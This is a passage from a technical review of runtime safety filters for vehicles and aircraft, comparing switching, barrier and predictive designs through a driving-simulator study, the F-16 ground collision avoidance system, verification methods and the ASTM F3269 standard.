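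The switch was a least-restrictive filter that handed all the controls to a learned backup when V(x) reached zero. If uh is the driver's input, the smooth filter solves

minimise |u - uh|² subject to Q(x, u) ≥ (1 - c)·V(x).

This is the discrete-time barrier condition with a learned score. Oh and colleagues set c to 0.3, so V can fall by at most 30 per cent per update. At 30 updates a second, V can still fall by two-thirds in a tenth of a second.

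In practice, the filter tries only 2,000 mixtures of the driver's input and the backup's action. Of those that pass, it picks the one closest to the driver's input. Searching more widely made the car less safe because the learned score contains errors. But because the filter considers only these mixtures, it can miss a smaller correction. For example, if the backup would brake and steer, the filter adjusts both in proportion, even when braking alone would be enough.

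#### Learning the safety value

The car's state is far too large for the grid method, since each observation contains 133 numbers. Oh and colleagues instead trained the score and the backup together by reinforcement learning, using the soft actor-critic algorithm. After each step, training moves Q(x, u) towards

(1 - d)·g + d·min{g, Q(x', u')},

where g is the margin in the next state x', u' is the backup's action there, and d = 0.992. With d = 1, this would be the usual rule that a state is only as safe as the worst moment still to come. The value just below 1 makes learning easier.

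The simulator restarts each run with the car standing still on the track, which teaches the network little about danger. A racing program therefore drove the car for up to 25 seconds, and then random or deliberately bad actions pushed it towards an accident. Some of these actions kept the throttle fully open, imitating a novice who misses a braking point. Learning started from the resulting state. Training took more than three weeks. Neither filter has a formal guarantee, because the score is only an approximation.

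#### What the drivers did and reported

Oh and colleagues hypothesized that the smooth filter would improve safety and satisfaction compared with no filter, without reducing drivers' control or comfort. They also hypothesized that it would improve control, comfort and satisfaction compared with the switch, without reducing safety.

They measured control by the difference between the driver's input and the input the car received. They measured comfort by jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and by the change in input from one update to the next. Drivers also rated two opposing statements on each topic, such as "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race", on a five-point scale. The table gives the results for the ten-minute session.

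| Outcome | Smooth filter compared with none | Smooth filter compared with switch |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| All failures | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Size of corrections | Not applicable | Smaller |
| Jerk and input changes | No significant difference | Smaller |
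| Confidence in driving safely | Higher | No significant difference |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Higher |
| Feeling of smoothness | No significant difference | Higher |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |
| Lap time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The switch intervened during 19.7 per cent of the session and the smooth filter during 30.3 per cent, but the switch changed drivers' inputs more when it acted. Its average correction was 0.305, compared with 0.184 for the smooth filter, on a scale where each of the three controls runs from -1 to 1. The paper gives no standardised effect sizes.

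Oh and colleagues do not make clear whether the averages of 0.184 and 0.305 cover the whole session or only the interventions. If they cover the whole session, the smooth filter made 40 per cent less correction in total. If they cover only the interventions, multiplying by the time spent intervening gives 0.056 and 0.060, a difference of 7 per cent. In that case, the drivers were responding mainly to how the filter spread its corrections.

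The results support most of both hypotheses, but the evidence that the smooth filter sacrifices neither safety nor the feeling of control is weaker. Oh and colleagues conclude that it is at least as safe as the switch, but finding no significant difference does not establish that. With 29 drivers in each group, the study could have missed a real difference in either direction. It could also have missed a difference in the feeling of control, which was highest on average in the unassisted group.

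Part of the gap in comfort may be due to the switch's backup controller rather than to switching itself, because the backup was a neural network trained without any reward for smoothness. Drivers also rated the switch as less predictable than no filter, but their ratings of the two statements about predictability were barely consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.175, where 0.7 is the usual minimum), so this result is unreliable.

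Questionnaires are also a poor substitute for accident counts. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) studied people steering a robot with computer assistance. One form of assistance had about the same collision rate as direct control, but participants felt much less safe with it.

A simulator study of one task leaves several questions open. The seats did not move, so the drivers could not feel the jolts that a hard switch would cause in a real car. They only had to restart after a crash, and they could not turn the filter off. They also raced so close to the limit that the filters were active for a fifth to a third of the session, which would be very unusual on a public road.

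Ten minutes is too short to show how drivers adapt over months. In the last session, both groups that had used a filter became slower while the unassisted group kept improving. This may be a sign of over-reliance, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### Why the F-16's system waits

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, engineers had fitted the F-16 with six earlier systems that warned pilots of a ground collision. The warnings often came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate did not change. The warnings also could not help a pilot who had lost consciousness.

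The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over the aircraft instead. Its developers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, report:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid a collision.

The programme's design paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, also explains that preventing nuisance warnings ranks above recovering the aircraft because a system protects nobody while it is off. Hobbs and colleagues write that this ranking proved critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The requirements guarantee that pilots can do so, and having that option increased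 their trust.

The developers then had to define a nuisance precisely enough to program. In flight tests in the 1990s, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They rated their anxiety and the timing of the recovery. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) explain in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that earlier work had measured nuisance by height above the ground, whereas this programme measured it in time.

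Pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which even the hardest recovery would clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. All the safety buffers for errors in the terrain map, the sensors and the model of the recovery have to fit within those 1.5 seconds. At 400 knots, the aircraft covers about 310 metres in that time.

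Pilots also wanted the recovery to be aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. The system pulls up at five times the acceleration of gravity, in a manoeuvre pilots already know from training. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other as a takeover approaches, so the takeover is not a complete surprise.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who named the absence of false alarms as the main reason they trusted the system. In a related case study, reported by Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, pilots said that the system never acted sooner than they would have. These pilots had all flown the system during its development, so they may have viewed it more favourably than pilots in general would.

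According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page, the system has made 12 saves involving 13 pilots. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

This evidence shows that a late, hard takeover can save lives without pilots switching the system off. The programme never compared it with a gentler filter, so the evidence does not show that such a filter would have failed. The systems that pilots rejected gave warnings, which require attention that a slight correction to the controls may not.

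Pilots can also adapt to a late takeover. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects the system to step in might fly more aggressively, or use the arrowheads to judge how low they can go.

### Intervening rarely or intervening gently

People who call a filter "least intrusive" can mean that it seldom intervenes or that its interventions are small. Hobbs and colleagues recommend measuring the two separately, by recording how long the filter is active and how much it changes the control signal. The two measures can conflict. In the racing study, the switch was active for less time, but the smooth filter changed the control signal less.

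The wall example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the vehicle keeps its present velocity x2. The time left before it has to brake fully is

T = h/(2·x2),

because h/2 is the distance it can spare. The barrier filter's limit on the acceleration, u ≤ γh/(2·x2) - 1, is therefore the same as

u ≤ γT - 1.

The filter first corrects a vehicle at full throttle when T = 2/γ. With γ = 1, that is 2 seconds before full braking becomes necessary, which is too early by the F-16 pilots' standard. With γ = 4, it is half a second, which meets their standard for timing. But the first corrections only ease off the throttle, and full braking comes only when T reaches zero, so the filter still does not produce the aggressive recovery the pilots wanted.

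In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) try to meet both demands with a barrier filter for a simulated F-16. They point out that pilots may see a weak correction as unnecessary, since they could have waited and made a harder one themselves. They call a recovery nuisance-free only if at least one control reaches its limit and the aircraft comes exactly as close to the ground as the buffer allows. They adjust the barrier condition to the aircraft's speed, pitch and bank so that the filter acts late and hard.

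The filter avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated dives. No pilots took part, so the study did not test whether they would accept it. The results show that a designer can choose when a filter intervenes separately from the type of filter, although a barrier filter tuned this way loses most of its gentleness.

The drivers and the pilots probably wanted different things because their situations differed. The racing drivers were conscious, inexperienced and constantly near the limit, so they had to share the controls with the filter for minutes at a time. An F-16 pilot may never need the system, and if it does act, the pilot is probably disoriented or unconscious, so a violent pull-up hardly affects their sense of control. A filter that repeatedly corrected an alert pilot during low-level flight would interfere with the mission.

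### When the primary controller is a neural network

The results on trust, satisfaction and the feeling of control do not carry over to neural networks, which do not resent a takeover or try to turn the safety system off. Some of the underlying concerns still apply. There is reason to intervene rarely, because every intervention can interrupt the task, and gently, because abrupt actions wear out hardware and jolt passengers.

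Oh and colleagues also tested their smooth filter with a neural network driving instead of a person. They ran it for ten minutes at each of ten values of c between 0.1 and 1. Smaller values, which make the filter act earlier, made the drive smoother but changed the network's inputs more on average. The setting used in the main study, c = 0.3, scored best when they gave equal weight to jerk, input changes and the size of the corrections. A designer who cares more about leaving the network's actions unchanged would choose a larger c.

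A network can also adapt to its filter, but only if it keeps learning while the filter is active. A designer can try to discourage dependence on the filter by changing the reward, as with the spacecraft agents. This is easier than changing a pilot's habits. If the network has stopped learning, even small corrections can cause trouble if they lead it into situations missing from its training data, as happened to the robot arm with the bag of sweets.

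Some aircraft will have both human and software controllers. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes flight tests of F-16s that AI agents can fly under human supervision, and *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the first flights have pilots on board. The pilot in such an aircraft feels every correction a filter makes and may find it annoying, although the software cannot.

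## What must be verified and certified in each design

A mathematical proof shows that a safety filter keeps a model of the machine safe. Software verification shows that the code computes what the proof assumes. A certificate is an authority's decision that a particular product meets the authority's rules. Papers use "certified" for all three, so an authority may never have examined a barrier function that a paper calls "certified".

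Hobbs and colleagues report that supporters of Simplex favour simple switching logic and backup actions planned in advance because these make verification easier. A switching filter's code is usually simpler than an optimiser's, but both designs need a proven safe set, and finding one is often the hardest part.

### What an assessor has to establish

| | Switching filter | Barrier filter | Predictive filter |
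|---|---|---|---|
| Safe set | The backup keeps the machine inside it | At every state in it, some permitted action satisfies the barrier condition | The terminal region is control invariant, and a safe plan exists at the start |
| Model | Predicts the next state, or a whole backup run | Gives the gradient of h and the effect of each action on h | Predicts the whole plan |
| Between updates | No violation before the next check | No violation while the computer holds the action | No violation between planned states |
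| Computation | The monitor decides and the switch acts before the deadline | The solver returns an action that satisfies the condition before the deadline | The solver returns a safe plan before the deadline |
| If the check or solver fails | The backup acts | A separate backup acts | The filter follows the stored plan |

Every design must also allow for delay. Suppose sensing, deciding and applying the brakes together take 0.2 units of time. If the vehicle approaches the wall at a velocity of 1 with the throttle fully open, h falls by 0.88 before the brakes respond. A filter that ignores this delay can act correctly at every update and still let the vehicle hit the wall.

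### Bb-Simplex and the time between updates

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive a switching rule from a barrier certificate, a function h that proves the backup controller safe. Their design is now called Bb-Simplex. At each update, the monitor predicts h one update ahead with a Taylor expansion:

predicted h = h + h'·η + h''·η²/2 + ...

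Here η is the time between updates, and h' and h'' are the first and second time derivatives of h under the proposed action. The expansion stops after a few terms, and λ bounds the error from leaving out the rest. The backup takes over if the predicted h minus λ is zero or less. It also takes over if the machine could leave its stated operating range before the next update, because λ is valid only inside that range.

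The proof has a gap because it uses the value of h predicted for the next update as a lower limit on h during the whole interval, but h can fall below zero and recover before that update.

In the wall example, suppose a vehicle is 0.0005 units from the wall and moving towards it at 0.025, and the primary controller proposes u = -0.5 for 0.1 time units. The vehicle stops halfway through this interval and is back where it started by the next update. At both updates h is 0.000375, but in between the vehicle goes 0.000125 units past the wall. The Taylor prediction is exact here, so λ is zero and the rule based on h does not engage the backup.

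The operating-range rule would catch this if the designer had entered the wall as a limit on position. That approach works for safety rules that limit a single variable. A more general fix is to use the lowest predicted h over the whole interval, which is easy to find because the prediction is a polynomial in time.

Damare and colleagues applied the design to a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, in which a neural network regulated the voltage from solar panels. The voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts. They tested the switch with a controller that kept raising the voltage towards the upper limit of 494.4 volts. Over 100 runs, the backup took over at 492.1 volts on average, about three updates before the limit, so the switching rule was not very conservative.

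The neural network ran on a computer outside the simulator and took 4.34 milliseconds to return an action, longer than the 3.2 milliseconds between updates, so each action arrived one update late. The monitor tests whichever action has arrived against the current state, so the safety argument still holds and only the trusted parts have to meet a deadline.

The argument is mathematical and has a working implementation, but the software has not been verified. The monitor is ordinary C code, and the researchers computed λ with a MATLAB optimiser that can settle on a local maximum and so underestimate the error. They also derived the rule from a simplified model, whose voltages differed from the simulator's by up to 0.21 per cent.

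### Proving that a barrier function is valid

A barrier function that looks sensible can still require more than the actuators can deliver. Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, simulated a car with a target speed of 24 metres per second behind one travelling at 13.89 metres per second. A higher-order barrier condition had to keep the gap at 10 metres or more. The program had a solution throughout the simulation when the brakes could decelerate the car at 0.4 times the acceleration of gravity, but sometimes had none when the limit was 0.375 times.

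The car with weaker brakes was not necessarily doomed. If b is the gap beyond the required 10 metres, their condition is

b'' + 2b' + b ≥ 0.

Ignoring drag, a car already at its target speed meets this limit when b is about 20 metres. Following the limit from there requires a peak deceleration of about 3.7 metres per second squared, slightly more than the weaker brakes provide. At that moment b is still about 11 metres and the car is closing at 7.4 metres per second, a speed difference that full braking would remove within about 7.5 metres. A program can therefore have no solution in a state from which a simple backup would succeed, which is a good reason to keep a backup, as Hobbs and colleagues advise.

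When the barrier function is a neural network, engineers cannot confirm that it is valid by inspecting a formula, and testing it at a million states leaves the states between them unchecked. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) identifies verifying these networks as the main computational bottleneck in using them as barrier functions. Exact methods become slow as the network grows, and every method becomes harder to apply as the machine gains state variables.

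Their method divides the states into small regions and encloses the network between two linear functions on each region. The barrier condition also depends on the network's gradient, so they bound that too. Working backwards through the layers, they multiply the bounds for one layer by those for the next. A product of two variables is not linear, but it has linear bounds. If p is at least P and q is at least Q, then (p - P)(q - Q) ≥ 0, which gives

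p·q ≥ P·q + Q·p - P·Q.

This is one of the McCormick bounds. If the resulting linear condition holds everywhere in a region, the original condition holds there too. If it fails, the method splits the region and checks each part, because the bounds are tighter on smaller regions. Vertovec and colleagues report that they can verify larger networks than the leading exact methods can.

The wall example shows why linear bounds help. Under full braking, dh/dt is -2·x2 + 2·x2, which is zero. If a verifier checks velocities x2 from 1 to 1.5 and bounds each term separately by constants, the negative term is at least -3 and the positive term is at least 2, so it can prove only that dh/dt is at least -1. That is too weak on the edge of the safe set, where dh/dt must be at least zero. Using smaller regions reduces the error but does not remove it. Linear bounds keep both terms as functions of the same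 x2, so they cancel.

For a neural network, the linear bounds are not exact, and a verifier needs some slack. The wall's safe set has none, because even full braking only just holds h constant. A designer can create slack by claiming less:

h(x) = -2·x1 - 1.25·x2².

Full braking now raises h at a rate of 0.5·x2, but the speed limit at two units from the wall drops from 2 to 1.79. The slack still shrinks to zero as the vehicle comes to rest, so a designer would have to treat very low velocities separately.

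There are also general-purpose tools for this work. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using one of them for control problems.

A switching filter with a learned safe set has the same problem. Its verifier must show that one particular backup controller keeps the machine inside the set, whereas the barrier filter's verifier may use whichever action works at each state. Relying on a single backup controller simplifies the calculation but can shrink the set that can be proven safe.

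### Solving the program before the deadline

If no action reaches the motors in time, the machine continues without feedback. Most solvers improve an answer step by step, and the number of steps can depend on the data. Active-set methods, a common type, are usually fast on small problems but can need exponentially many steps in the worst case. Engineers often cap the number of steps. Wu and colleagues call this "cheating" because the answer may not be accurate enough when the solver reaches the cap.

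Their solver, EIQP, takes a number of steps that depends only on the size of the problem and the required accuracy:

N = log((n + 1)/ε) / -log(1 - 0.414213/√(n + 1)), rounded up.

Here n is the number of inequality constraints in the solver's standard form, and ε is the permitted error. For ε = 10⁻⁸, the solver always takes 110 steps when n = 5 and 545 when n = 99. Each step requires a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the total is known before the machine starts.

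The solver must also detect when a program has no solution, so that a backup can take over. Wu and colleagues tested three solvers on random programs with contradictory constraints. EIQP detected every one. MATLAB's standard solver did poorly, particularly when the objective curved much more steeply in some directions than in others, and the widely used solver OSQP also missed some. An ordinary barrier filter avoids this uneven curvature because |u - up|² curves equally in all directions. Penalties on slack variables, or different weights for different actuators, make the curvature uneven again.

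On the cruise-control problem, EIQP took 0.065 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The time varied even though the proof fixes the number of operations, because running time also depends on the processor and on whatever else it is running. Wu and colleagues measured the time on a desktop Mac. An assessor would want a worst-case figure for the computer in the vehicle.

They also used the solver for predictive control of a model of an experimental F-16, updating every 50 milliseconds. This was an ordinary tracking controller, but a predictive filter with a linear model solves the same type of problem.

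| Planning horizon (steps) | Time (ms) | Average constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 15 | 22.8 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 47.6 | 0.0009 |
| 25 | 86.3 | 0.0103 |

With a 20-step horizon, the solver met its deadline, but the controller slightly violated its constraints. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the calculation's greater sensitivity to small errors over longer horizons. A stricter tolerance ε would remove the violations but take longer, so they chose 10 steps. An assessor has to check the accuracy and the deadline together, and the safe set needs a margin at least as large as the error the solver may leave.

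The solver's own code is a single C file, but it calls LAPACK and BLAS, two large linear algebra libraries, which the assessor must also trust. The proof applies only to convex programs. Many predictive filters use nonlinear models whose planning problems are not convex, and the proof establishes no comparable limit on the number of steps for them.

#### When a formula is enough

A barrier filter with one constraint and one actuator does not need a solver. It can compute each action with a short formula and clip the result to the hardware limits. This fixed sequence of arithmetic is about as easy to verify as a switching filter's monitor, and easier if the monitor simulates a long backup run. The difficulty of certifying optimisation in a barrier filter therefore depends on how many constraints and actuators it has.

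An error in the gradient of h can make a filter unsafe even when the code computes h correctly. On the edge of the safe set, at (-0.5, 1), the correct condition is -2 - 2u ≥ 0, which requires full braking. If a programming mistake makes the gradient with respect to velocity 25 per cent too large, the condition becomes -2 - 2.5u ≥ 0 and the filter permits u = -0.8. The vehicle then leaves the safe set and hits the wall. Region-based switching filters and barrier filters that test h at the next update don't use the gradient.

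The risk is greater in barrier filters that simulate a backup controller, because they also compute how each simulated state depends on the current state. If this computation is wrong, the simulated trajectory still looks correct. Engineers can test for the mistake by changing the starting state slightly, simulating again and checking that the simulated states change by about the computed amount.

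### Checking the answer instead of the solver

Checking that an action is safe can be much easier than finding one by optimisation, so a designer can leave the solver unverified and put a small trusted check after it. In the wall example, the check predicts the next state under the solver's action and accepts the action only if h is not negative in that state. If the action fails the check or arrives late, the system applies full braking. The safety proof for the region-based switching filter then covers the whole arrangement, with the solver in place of the primary controller, so a poor answer from the solver may interfere more than necessary but cannot cause an accident.

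For a predictive filter, the check simulates the proposed plan and confirms that it breaks no rule and ends in the terminal region. If the check rejects the plan, the machine takes the next action from the stored plan. Black-box Simplex treats its backup controller the same way. This approach needs a model accurate enough for the whole plan, but no proof about the planner.

The filter now contains a hard switch, with the jolts and possible chattering that the optimiser was meant to avoid, though the switch will rarely act if the solver is reliable. The designer also has to provide a backup, so an explicit barrier filter loses its theoretical advantage of not needing one.

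Researchers have verified both kinds of component more directly. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method takes a model proved safe with a theorem prover and derives a monitor from it by further proof. The monitor checks whether the machine's measured behaviour agrees with the model. As long as it does, the model's safety proof also applies to the machine. In the wall example, full braking for 0.1 time units should lower the velocity by 0.1. If the velocity falls by only 0.08, the monitor detects that the brakes are weak, but only after the step, so the safe set still needs enough margin for the vehicle to stop.

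In *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control*, Cohen, Feron and Garoche (2020) formally verified solver code for the ellipsoid method and analysed its rounding errors. This method is usually slower than those in everyday solvers, but its simple steps make it easier to verify formally. Engineers can therefore verify optimisation code, though it takes far more effort than verifying a comparison between two numbers.

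### Separate parts and their contracts

The best argument for switching is that engineers can verify the parts of the design one at a time. Hobbs and colleagues describe assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part has a contract stating what it guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. If every assumption matches another part's guarantee, the contracts together prove the whole system is safe.

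In the wall example, the sensors might be guaranteed to measure position and velocity to within 0.01. At velocities up to 2, errors of that size can change the calculated h by about 0.06. The monitor therefore passes an action only if it predicts that h will be at least 0.06 at the next update, which guarantees that the true h will not be negative then. The backup must keep h non-negative, provided h is non-negative when it takes over. Separate teams can verify the sensors, monitor and backup, and the monitor's proof still holds if the backup is replaced by another that meets the same contract.

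A barrier filter can also have a contract, but it is harder to divide because a single calculation produces both its decision and its correction. Contracts also fail if an assumption is false, as when the inspection spacecraft's separate filters relied on one another to move out of the way.

Switching logic becomes more complicated when there are several backups. Suppose a drone is about to hit the ground and also about to cross a geofence, the invisible boundary of its permitted area. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular system that deals with the most critical threat first, as a human pilot would, so it might cross the geofence to avoid the ground. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. The same conflict arises in both designs. A switching filter has to decide which threat takes priority, while a barrier filter's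 program may have no solution that satisfies both constraints.

Much of the remaining work does not depend on how the filter intervenes. The F-16's ground avoidance system must not act during landing or refuelling, or when a system it depends on has failed. If it acted on data from a faulty navigation sensor, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. A barrier filter on the same aircraft would need the same protections.

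### What the aviation standard allows

The standards organisation ASTM published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in drones, as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). It follows the Simplex design. A safety monitor watches the aircraft, and a switch gives control to either the unverified "complex function" or a "recovery control function". Its replacement, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), has a wider scope that may include crewed aircraft and ground systems. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec still listed the 2021 edition as current in June 2026.

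Hobbs and colleagues write that the second edition "opens the door" to other kinds of filter, which was one of the aims of the revision. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the group that drafted the standard, say the group wanted performance-based requirements so that designers could use different architectures. But the 2021 edition only partly accommodates other filters. ASTM still names a switch and a recovery function among the components, and defines the switch as the part that passes on the one output the monitor has selected.

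A designer could make a barrier filter fit this description by splitting it into a monitor that tests the proposed action against the barrier condition and a recovery function that computes the closest permitted action. The output would be the same as an ordinary barrier filter's.

Unlike a conventional backup, the recovery function in this version would need the primary controller's proposal as an input. The standard does not let trusted parts use unverified data directly, so an input manager would have to check the proposal first.

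A faulty neural network can output "not a number", the code that computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether such a value is at least zero is false, so a switching filter that requires h ≥ 0 rejects the proposal and uses its backup. But a barrier filter that calculates a correction from the same proposal could send "not a number" to the motors.

The first edition is also poorly suited to frequent small corrections, because it treats repeated use of a recovery function during one mission as a possible sign that the complex function is not working properly. In the docking experiments, barrier filters often corrected even well-behaved controllers, so a filter's normal operation could be mistaken for evidence of a fault.

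Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the trusted parts need the level of assurance that the function they protect would otherwise have needed. If a failure of that function could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet the most demanding level. For a barrier filter, that would include the solver and its libraries, unless a separate trusted check and backup make the solver's errors harmless. The designer must also show that every operating point has a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery function that can deal with it. Wherever either is missing, the aircraft may not use the complex function.

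Less evidence is needed when the risk is lower. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of a cargo drone that flies low over unpopulated areas. Its runtime assurance system ends the flight if the drone crosses a geofence. This keeps the drone away from people and limits the harm that an error in its other software could do.

The standard gives an applicant a way to organise the evidence, but the aviation authority decides whether to accept it, so an applicant can follow the standard and still not be certified. One of Nagarajan's co-authors works for the US Federal Aviation Administration and contributed an example to the standard, a learning autopilot with both an automatic recovery function and a pilot who can take over. This involvement of agency staff does not mean that the agency has approved either design.

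Switching has a practical precedent in the F-16's ground avoidance system, which went through a full military development programme and entered service in 2014. The Robotarium's barrier filter also protects real machines, but no aviation authority ever had to approve its safety case.
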